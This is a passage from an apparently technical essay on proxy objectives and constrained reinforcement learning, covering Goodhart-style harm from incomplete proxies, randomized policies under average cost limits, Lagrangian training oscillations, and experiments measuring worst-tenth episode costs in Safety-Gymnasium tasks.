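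He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that complete optimization will eventually leave people worse off than at the start. The condition also fits the common worry that an agent will damage something that already works.

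In the recommender, the highest possible total with one attribute at zero is 17.3. Actual Balance therefore holds if an omitted attribute starts above zero and the total starts above 17.3. The system that started at 16 fails this condition but still ended worse off, at 14.1, so Actual Balance is not necessary for harm, though it is sufficient.

Showing that a harmful proxy exists also does not show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railroad switches. People value three of the possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy could match the first three values exactly and still give the crash a value of 1. They prove that in continuous worlds such a proxy can pass any test that tolerates even a small rate of disagreement, because the error can be confined to a tiny region. They acknowledge that this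 construction is not very natural and that they have no estimate of how often training would lead to it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic, arguing that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization because a mismatch between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions that would keep it harmless. That may be right, but it is not based on a measured failure rate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result covers every increasing proxy that omits an attribute, so it does not depend on how likely any one strange proxy is. Its relevance depends on whether the omitted attributes compete for the same resource, how far they can fall, and whether the agent can control them.

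The result also depends on complete optimization. The theorems describe where the agent ends up if it keeps optimizing, but not how soon the harm begins. An agent that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) and stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have produced the best possible outcome despite a seriously incomplete proxy. This possibility makes it appealing to stop optimization early or to use quantilizers, which choose at random among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

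### Protecting what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to their model would help. The simplest is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy then measures true utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the agent may have little room to improve anything. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, and the agent can't improve on how the other two attributes use the remaining 2.

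Another approach is to update the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommender, the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, a small enough increase in the proxy also increases true utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), ad revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right attributes to include. The guarantee no longer holds at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop the agent.

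This guarantee requires an efficient agent, meaning one that reduces omitted attributes only when doing so helps the proxy. Without that assumption, an agent might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not interfere when they try to change its proxy.

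Even then, progress can stall. Suppose the system starts at about (1, 1, 1, 9.85) and the proxy can include only two attributes. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the guarantee does not apply, even though the total is only 12.8.

Combining the two approaches removes this obstacle. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the agent could first trade diversity for ad revenue until both equal 5, and then do the same with well-being and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to the best state if, in addition to compactness, true utility is concave (it has no increasing returns) and the cost function is convex.

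Neth doubts that designers could carry this out. The proxy may eventually have to include any of the attributes, so designers would need to be able to measure all of them. They would also need to know the sensitivities, which depend on the true utility function, and to hold constant things they may be unable to observe. If they could do all this, they would have little need for a proxy.

Better measurement may still be worth its cost. Neth compares that cost with the utility lost by maximizing the proxy instead of the true objective. In the recommender, the loss is 5.9 when the limit is 100 and 2.9 when it is 25, so designers who give an agent a larger budget should be willing to spend more on adding what its objective leaves out.

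## Cost limits in reinforcement learning and why the best policy can be a mixture

So far, each agent has known exactly how much of its resource a plan would use. A program trained by reinforcement learning often acts in a partly random environment, so the same policy may have a low cost in one episode, or run of the task, and a high cost in the next. Designers therefore often limit the average cost. The best policy under such a limit can be a random mixture of a dangerous policy and a timid one, even when a moderate policy is available.

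The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman developed in a 1999 book, adds a cost c(s, a) to each action a in state s. As Anwar, Malik and colleagues explain in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent must maximize its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget b.

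### Policies as points in a polytope

An agent's expected reward is not linear in its action probabilities. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right twice in a row, and any other move ends the episode. If it moves right with probability p each time, its expected reward is p². A robot with p = 0.5, midway between never and always moving right, gets the reward only a quarter of the time.

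The relationship becomes linear if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This description is the occupancy measure, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define as

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. Expected cost has the same form, with c in place of R.

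Now suppose the robot flips a coin before each episode and then either always moves right or never does. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, and it wins half the time. It can get the same occupancy measure without the initial coin flip by choosing each action a in state s with probability η(s, a) divided by the total for s. It then moves right with probability 0.5 on the first move and 1 on the second, because with the coin flip, only the episodes in which it always moves right reach the second state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that looks only at the current state.

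A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so with nine states and four actions there are 4⁹, or 262,144, deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues show that the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, and that every point in it is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

The vertices all come from deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for long-run averages. In the proof, a policy that randomizes in some state is a blend of two policies that differ only in that state, so its point lies between theirs and cannot be a vertex. Since a linear objective has an optimum at a vertex, an agent with no cost limit never needs to randomize.

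### What a cost limit changes

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a cost limit cuts the polytope along a plane and removes every point whose expected cost exceeds the limit. Some vertices of the remaining polytope are deterministic policies that satisfy the limit. The others lie where the plane crosses an edge of the original polytope. An edge typically joins two deterministic policies that differ in one state, so at each new vertex the agent randomizes only in that state.

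If every policy that would be best without the cost limit exceeds it, the best policy within the limit uses the whole budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by contradiction. If the best permitted policy left some of the budget unused, the agent could mix in a small amount of a policy that is best without the limit. This would raise the expected reward, and a small enough amount would keep the expected cost within budget, so the original policy could not have been the best.

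Adding limits may require slightly more randomization. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. The proof assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) improves on the usual count by including only binding, independent limits. With r such limits, the agent can make one random draw at the start among at most r + 1 deterministic policies. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that for a class of problems that eventually end, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals on d measures.

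The counting rule for linear plans gives the same answer. The probabilities must add up to one, which counts as one more limit, so with a single cost limit, at most two policies need a positive probability.

### A mixture that beats the moderate policy

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. In every episode, the reckless policy earns 100 and costs 50, the moderate policy earns 75 and costs 25, and the cautious policy earns 60 and costs nothing. The limit on expected cost is 25.

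The moderate policy has an average cost of 25, exactly the permitted amount. But if the agent is reckless in half its episodes and cautious in the other half, its average cost is also 25 and its average reward is 80. No permitted policy does better, because none of the three earns more than 60 plus 0.8 times its cost, which is 80 at an average cost of 25.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes | Episodes costing more than 25 |
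|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Moderate | 75 | 25 | 25 | None |
| Half reckless, half cautious | 80 | 25 | 50 | Half |
| Reckless | 100 | 50 | 50 | All |

Half of the mixture's episodes cost twice the limit, although its averages look like those of a compromise. Tightening the limit makes the reckless episodes rarer but no milder. With a limit of 10, the agent is reckless in 20 percent of episodes, and each of those still costs 50.

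An average limit restricts how often severe episodes can happen. If costs are never negative and the limit is b, Markov's inequality implies that the share of episodes costing k or more cannot exceed b/k. Under a limit of 25, at most half of all episodes can cost 50 or more, and at most 2.5 percent can cost 1,000 or more. This may be adequate protection against small, repeated damage, such as wear on a machine, but it is poor protection against a disaster that must not happen even once.

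The mixture earns more because risk has increasing returns in this example. The first 25 units of cost add 15 to the reward, and the next 25 add 25. If the moderate policy earned more than 80, say 85, the agent would follow it in every episode. Under a limit of 30, the agent would still mix policies, but less extremely, using the moderate policy in 80 percent of episodes and the reckless one in 20 percent, for an average reward of 88. Developers can therefore reduce the incentive for extreme episodes by finding a better moderate policy, without changing the limit.

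How the agent randomizes between the two policies also affects the danger. Suppose the reckless and cautious policies differ only in one state, which the agent visits 100 times per episode, and each risky action there costs 0.5 and adds 0.4 to the reward. If the agent flips a coin once per episode, the episode costs either 0 or 50. If it flips a coin at every visit, the average reward and cost are the same, but only about 2 percent of episodes cost more than 30. Both methods therefore meet the same limit on expected cost. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) praises policies that make few random choices for their "pleasing aesthetic property", but in this case making fewer random choices makes extreme episodes more common.

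Developers may not want an agent that behaves randomly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random choices make a system harder to explain and to hold accountable. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with a single limit on a long-run average can also act optimally by rotating between policies in a fixed order. In the example, the agent would alternate between reckless and cautious episodes.

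Requiring a single deterministic policy can substantially reduce reward. If the limit fell from 25 to 24, the moderate policy would break it, and the only deterministic policy left would be the cautious one, which earns 60. The best mixture would still earn 79.2. In larger problems, even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

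### Why a price does not select the mixture

In the three-policy example, the best reward under a limit b between 0 and 50 is 60 + 0.8b, so the shadow price is 0.8. If the designer replaces the limit with a charge of 0.8 per unit of cost, the reckless and cautious policies both earn 60 after the charge, and the moderate one earns 55. The agent is then indifferent between always being reckless, always being cautious and every mixture of the two. No price alone makes it choose the even mixture, since it is always reckless at a price of 0.79 and always cautious at 0.81.

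The same thing happens whenever the best permitted policy has to randomize. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that at the right multiplier, a line segment of policies ties for best, including deterministic policies that do not solve the original problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but the opponent could exploit any strategy that doesn't use the same mix.

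*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two limits. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region between them. From the middle, it must move to one of the outer regions, and from an outer region, it can stay or return to the middle. It can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which divides its time equally among the three regions.

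No fixed set of rewards for visiting the regions makes this policy the only optimal one. If all three regions give the same reward, every policy does equally well. If the outer regions both give more reward than the middle, the robot can do best by staying in one of them forever. If they both give less, it returns to the middle every other step and spends too little time in the outer regions.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the price while the agent operates, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays below. In the three-policy example, suppose the price starts at 0.78 and changes after each episode by 0.002 times the difference between the cost and 25. The agent first follows the reckless policy, so the price rises to 0.83. It then switches to the cautious policy, and the price returns to 0.78. The agent alternates between the two policies indefinitely,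 so its average reward is 80 and its average cost is 25.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this procedure meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. But the price does not settle on a value that developers can keep. If they stopped adjusting it at 0.78, the agent would be reckless in every episode. The researchers therefore train a policy that takes the current price as an input, and they keep updating the price after deployment.

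### What a price on time does in a gridworld

In the three-policy example, the penalty applied to the harm itself. Designers also penalize the use of resources such as time, and a high penalty on time can make an agent take more risks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig show this with a small grid in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition).

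The grid has four columns and three rows. An agent starts in the bottom left corner, at (1, 1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. A wall blocks (2, 2). The top right corner, (4, 3), is an exit worth +1, and the square below it, (4, 2), is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. Its total reward is the value of the exit minus a penalty for every step.

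An agent at (3, 1) can take two routes. The shortcut goes up through (3, 2), where each attempt to continue upward has a 10 percent chance of slipping into the bad exit. The other route goes back to the start and around the wall. The table gives the agent's best policy at four penalty levels, with no discounting.

| Price per step | Best policy from (3, 1) | Average number of steps | Chance of the bad exit |
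|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Long route, always steering away from the bad exit | 10.3 | 0 percent |
| 0.04 | Long route, with a small risk after a slip | 8.4 | 2.6 percent |
| 0.2 | Shortcut past the bad exit | 3.8 | 13.5 percent |
| 2 | Straight to the bad exit | 2.5 | 99 percent |

According to the third edition, the agent takes no risks when the penalty per step is below 0.0221. At (3, 2), it pushes against the wall until it happens to slip up or down, because trying to move up could send it into the bad exit. Between 0.0850 and 0.4278, it takes the shortest route to the good exit despite the danger. Above 1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1, because the good exit is worth only 2 more than the bad one, which is less than the added penalty for a slightly longer trip.

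In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) works through the same grid and concludes that better conditions lead to a more conservative policy. But an agent can become too conservative. If each step earns a reward instead of a penalty, the agent avoids both exits and never finishes.

The agent's objective includes the loss of 1 at the bad exit, unlike the cases in which the objective omitted what people value. The agent accepts the loss because the penalty for time has become large relative to it. A designer who raises the time penalty to make an agent more efficient should therefore check whether the penalties for harm are still large enough.

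The policy also changes in jumps. As the penalty per step rises past about 0.045, the agent at (3, 1) switches to the shortcut, and its average trip falls from 8.4 steps to 4.1. No penalty produces an average of six steps unless the agent happens to break a tie in the right way. To use all of an average limit of six steps, the agent would have to take the shortcut in some episodes and the long route in others.

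A strict deadline has a similar effect to a high penalty per step. Russell and Norvig note that with only three steps left at (3, 1), the agent must go up to have any chance of reaching the good exit, while with a hundred steps left, it can take the long route. The best action in a square therefore depends on the number of steps left, whereas with a fixed penalty per step and no deadline, it depends only on the square.

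### Limits on the average and limits on every episode

A limit that applies only on average lets safe episodes offset dangerous ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which the average safety score must be at least zero. The agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first action counts. An agent that starts on the right always adds 1 to both its reward and its safety score. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes neither, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward but subtracts 1 from its safety score.

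If the agent always starts on the left, it is never allowed to move. If it starts there 80 percent of the time, it can move in a quarter of those episodes, and if it starts there half the time, it can move in all of them. Moving is equally harmful in each case, but the agent can do it more often when more of its other episodes are safe.

A limit on every episode removes this possibility. If every episode in the three-policy example must have a cost of at most 25, the agent cannot use the reckless policy at all, so the moderate policy is best. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same point about limits on each step. Mixing a high-reward action that breaks the limit with a safe one can be strictly better than any single action when the limit applies to the average, but the agent gains nothing by randomizing when every possible action must satisfy the limit.

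An average limit of zero is an exception. Anwar and colleagues point out that it forbids every action with a cost, because no episode can have a negative cost to offset a positive one. In their own experiments, they used a very small positive limit instead, because their learned cost function gave every action at least a tiny cost and no policy could have satisfied a limit of exactly zero.

Limits on the worst cases fall between these extremes. One measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10 percent. In the three-policy example, CVaR is 50 for the even mixture and 25 for the moderate policy. If the designer limits CVaR to 25, the moderate policy is again the best choice. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows how to train for such limits by including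 the cost so far in the state and penalizing the agent once an episode exceeds its limit. Different penalties correspond to different limits, and an infinite penalty rules out every violation.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compares average and per-episode limits in a small example with a budget of 0.5. One action always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The other costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8. Under an average limit, the second action is better, because its expected cost of 0.5 is within the budget. But if an episode ends without a reward once it exceeds the budget, the first action is better, because the second earns 0.8 only half the time, or 0.4 on average.

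Their other example is meant to show that the best action can depend on the budget left. The agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action with no cost that is worth 0.5 and one with a cost of 0.5 that is worth 1. But with a budget of 0.5, a first cost of 1 ends the episode, so the agent makes the choice only when it has its full budget left.

The example works if the first cost is changed to 0 or 0.25. An agent with 0.5 left should take the expensive action, and an agent with 0.25 left should take the free one, for an average reward of 0.75. If the agent ignores its remaining budget, it earns 0.5 on average whichever action it chooses, and randomizing does not help. Under an average cost limit of 0.5, it could take the expensive action 75 percent of the time without tracking its remaining budget and earn 0.875 on average, but 37.5 percent of episodes would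 then cost 0.75.

A per-episode limit is harder to work with because the agent needs a separate decision for each combination of state and remaining budget, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of budgets. Chen and colleagues also show that when costs can take any value, a tiny change in the remaining budget can change which action is best. Suppose one action costs slightly less than the remaining budget and earns 0, a second costs exactly the remaining budget and earns 0.5, and a third costs slightly more and earns 1. The agent should choose the second, but with a slightly larger budget it could earn 1, and with a slightly smaller one it would earn 0. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing a small overrun or replacing the strict cutoff with a penalty proportional to the overrun.

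## What constrained reinforcement learning experiments find at the limit

In the examples so far, the agent already follows the best permitted policy. In practice, training has to find that policy and often produces a different one. A trained agent may behave badly under a limit because the best permitted policy is itself bad, as when a mixture includes reckless episodes, and designers then need a different limit. If training instead missed the best policy, they need a better training method.

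### How training enforces a limit

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price that changes during training. The training program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its average cost, J. If the limit is d, the program then changes the multiplier λ to

max(0, λ + K(J − d)),

where K sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls toward zero while the cost is below it. After each change, the program improves the policy slightly, counting every unit of cost as a loss of λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a "learned price". It warns that a price that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy too cautious.

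Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead. In the general scheme that Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) describe in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the current policy is small. The cap on KL divergence is needed because the estimates come from episodes of the current policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. The cap applies only to individual updates, so many updates can still change the policy greatly. Because the estimates are approximate, CPO can also exceed the cost limit.

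### Why the multiplier overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why the cost tends to swing back and forth across the limit in Lagrangian training. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks as the cost returns to the limit. The large multiplier then pushes the cost far below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats.

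Suppose the ten-hour agent works x hours, earning 3 and incurring a penalty λ for each hour. Let x change at the rate 3 − λ and λ at the rate x − 10. Starting from x = 10 and λ = 2, the solution is x = 10 + sin t and λ = 3 − cos t. The hours keep swinging between 9 and 11, and the penalty between 2 and 4. Their averages, 10 and 3, equal the budget and its shadow price, but the agent is over its limit half the time. Curvature in the objective or the constraint can damp these swings, but this example is linear.

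A similar cycle between reckless and cautious policies was useful in the three-policy example because the penalty kept adjusting after deployment. Developers who deploy only the last policy from training may get a reckless or a cautious one, depending on when training stopped.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current violation. In the ten-hour example, this makes the swings die out. They added another term that raises the multiplier when the constrained quantity is climbing, before that quantity reaches the limit. They tested these changes in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. With a four-legged robot, raising K alone removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term removed most of the swings and kept the reward high.

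Researchers are still trying to reduce erratic behavior near the limit. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, attribute it to penalties that start only after a violation, and add a damping term that can act slightly earlier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

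The multiplier in training also differs from a true shadow price, which has to be calculated from the best policy for each limit. Training adjusts the multiplier based on the current policy, which may be far from the best.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the difference can be. If we hold a policy fixed at an average cost of c and let the multiplier λ range from 0 to some maximum, the exact solution is the λ that minimizes λ(d − c), where d is the cost limit. This is 0 if c is below d and the maximum if c is above d, however small the gap. In the three-policy example, the shadow price at a limit of 25 is 0.8, but the exact multiplier for a fixed policy would be 0 at a cost of 24.9 and the maximum at 25.1.

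Gradual updates soften this jump, but a high multiplier may still mean only that training has not yet found a way to reduce the cost, so it does not show that loosening the limit would be worth much. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth response that can begin before the policy breaks the limit. On HASARD, a set of tasks seen through a first-person camera, their method earned more reward than a human baseline in six of eighteen settings while keeping the average cost within the limit.

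### The worst tenth of episodes

Most such experiments report only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Each type of violation adds 1 to the cost at every step in which it occurs, and the limit was 25 per episode.

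Each final policy ran for 100 test episodes, each with a new layout. The robot always took its policy's average action, so the variation in cost came from the layouts, not from random choices. The table shows all five algorithms. SAC, TRPO and PPO are standard training methods, here combined with a multiplier. FOCOPS is another method that limits average cost. Return is the total reward in an episode.

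| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
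| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. The highest figure comes from a single training run, but three runs of the same algorithm in a later comparison averaged 475, or 19 times the limit.

Eight of the nine rows also exceed the limit on average cost, which the algorithms were supposed to enforce, so these failures don't show that a policy can meet the average limit and still have very high costs in its worst episodes. Part of the excess may come from testing the policy's average action, while training controls the cost of a policy that acts partly at random.

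Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the average limit. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for about three-quarters of its total cost, and the other episodes averaged a cost of less than 6. This pattern resembles the mixture of reckless and cautious episodes, but that mixture was optimal because it earned a high reward. CPO earned only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best algorithms.

Other results suggest that CPO's low return was a failure of training. On the same task and limit, Ma and colleagues obtained a return of 17.2 from CPO at an average cost of 26.4, and 22.4 from their own method at a cost of 26.7. If a robot that stands still has zero return and zero cost, one trained with their method could meet the limit by standing still in about 6 percent of episodes, and its return would be about 21. The comparison is rough because Ma and colleagues used only 10 test episodes per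 run and did not report the worst tenth.

### Four attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four families of stronger constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one random seed each.

Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, which trained a model to predict whether the robot could avoid future violations. One version maximized reward where the model predicted safety and minimized predicted violations everywhere else. In another four runs, the robot observed its remaining budget as part of the state, and a penalty replaced the reward once the budget was gone.

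Twelve runs used tail-driven Lagrangian methods, which adjusted the multiplier in response to bad episodes instead of the average. These methods used the ten most recent episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode and the signal was probably noisy. The remaining nine runs predicted a range of possible future costs for each action and penalized the high end.

None of these methods worked. As the constraints tightened on PointGoal1, the return approached zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. On PointButton1, runs from the two families tested there also had returns near zero, with tail costs between 200 and 420.

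Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that a penalty on danger also discourages the task. That could explain the lost reward, but not why the cost stayed high. A robot that stands still also earns about zero reward, and it has almost no cost unless it starts inside a hazard. The trained policies were much worse than this available alternative, so training failed. The experiments do not settle whether any policy could earn a high return with a safe tail.

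### Why the tail was easier to control in locomotion

The results were much better in locomotion tasks, where a robot runs forward and each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the total cost. Tetteh and Fleming compared standard algorithms with OQ-SAC, a method that penalizes the high end of predicted costs and explores actions that might turn out well. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian. Most values are averages of three training runs, and the cost limit is again 25.

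| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
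| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC kept tail costs within the limit in every run on three running tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. No method did so on any navigation task. On PointPush1, average costs were within the limit despite a bad tail. OQ-SAC averaged 20 and SAC-Lagrangian averaged 8, but their costs in the worst tenth were 204 and 76, respectively.

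OQ-SAC's special features do not explain its success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it remained safe in every run when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the tail penalty or the optimistic exploration. Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also keep the tail within the limit when trained to target an average cost below 25. SAC-Lagrangian did so on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 and earned a reward of 1,693. PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper with a target of 5 and earned 1,319. Each of these two Lagrangian results comes from one run.

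OQ-SAC also kept its multiplier fixed during training, so it applied a penalty instead of enforcing a limit. In one Ant run with a self-adjusting multiplier, the return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored −628. Runs with fixed multipliers averaged 2,656, but the suitable multiplier depended on the task, so a developer would have to find one for each task.

Tetteh and Fleming infer that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a test of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every HalfCheetah episode, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7 percent of all episodes were safe.

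The type of task may matter for a simpler reason. A running robot can stay below the threshold in every episode by controlling its speed, while a navigating robot meets a new arrangement of hazards each time, some harder than others. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so the study cannot separate the effect of hazards from other differences between the two types of task.

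Another test varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost rose to 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. It stayed within the limit in 94 percent of episodes, but its return was −0.4 and its worst-tenth cost was 116.

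The tail was unsafe even with one hazard, but every run used the same multiplier. A higher multiplier might have led the robot to go around a single hazard. Each tail figure also averages only ten episodes per run, so small differences between methods mean little. Several methods failed on dense-hazard navigation, but this doesn't establish that the tail there is uncontrollable.

### Letting the agent see its remaining budget

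The runs that included the remaining budget in the state followed the method in *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which limits the cost of every episode instead of the average cost across episodes.

In the double-pendulum experiment, CPO and a Lagrangian method trained under an average limit learned to favor the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit, but their costs varied widely between episodes. A better training method might not change this, because favoring the task from some positions can raise the total reward and an average limit permits it. A limit on every episode requires the agent to be safe from each starting position.

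When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum policy but kept the penalty, the policy used much less than its budget and did worse on the task. It could not detect when it was close to the limit, so it acted cautiously all the time. On a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget did little harm because every episode started in nearly the same position and used the budget in a similar way.

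Raising the penalty for exceeding the budget from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations on the double pendulum. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more bad episodes, probably because penalties that large disrupt training.

Sootla and colleagues also had some success with navigation. Only a few episodes broke the limit, and most earned as much reward as under a Lagrangian method, although a few earned very little. A constraint on the worst 1 percent of episodes was competitive there but still allowed many violations, and it failed on a robot-arm task. Their navigation task had a single unsafe region, and they set the limit at the average for an agent trained without constraints, so it was probably much easier than the crowded layouts where the same idea failed for Tetteh and Fleming.

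### Changing the budget during training

A budget included in the policy's input is also easy to vary during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a strict budget and gradually loosen it to the intended limit. Policies trained on smaller budgets had usually shown smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because they quickly learned to avoid the most dangerous actions. A controller raises the budget when costs are well below it and lowers it when they are well above. In their experiments, this could reduce violations during training.

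Ma and colleagues instead start with a loose budget so that the agent can explore, and then tighten it. Their method alternates between maximizing reward under the current cost budget and minimizing cost without letting the reward fall. The cost the agent reaches in the second stage becomes the next budget. Starting with a loose budget makes violations more likely early in training, so the method suits simulations better than real machines.

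In a test on a simulated four-legged robot with several cost limits, the adaptive budget produced a normalized reward of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a preset schedule that tightened over time and 0.85 for a fixed budget. All three policies met the same final limits. The limits therefore allowed the higher reward, and training with the fixed budget had settled on a policy that was too cautious.

Adaptive budgets can also leave a policy too cautious. On PointCircle1, where the cost limit was 25, Ma and colleagues' method ended with an average cost of 1.1 and a return of 27.1. CPO achieved a return of 32.7 at a cost of 12.9, well within the limit.

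### How training can collapse into caution

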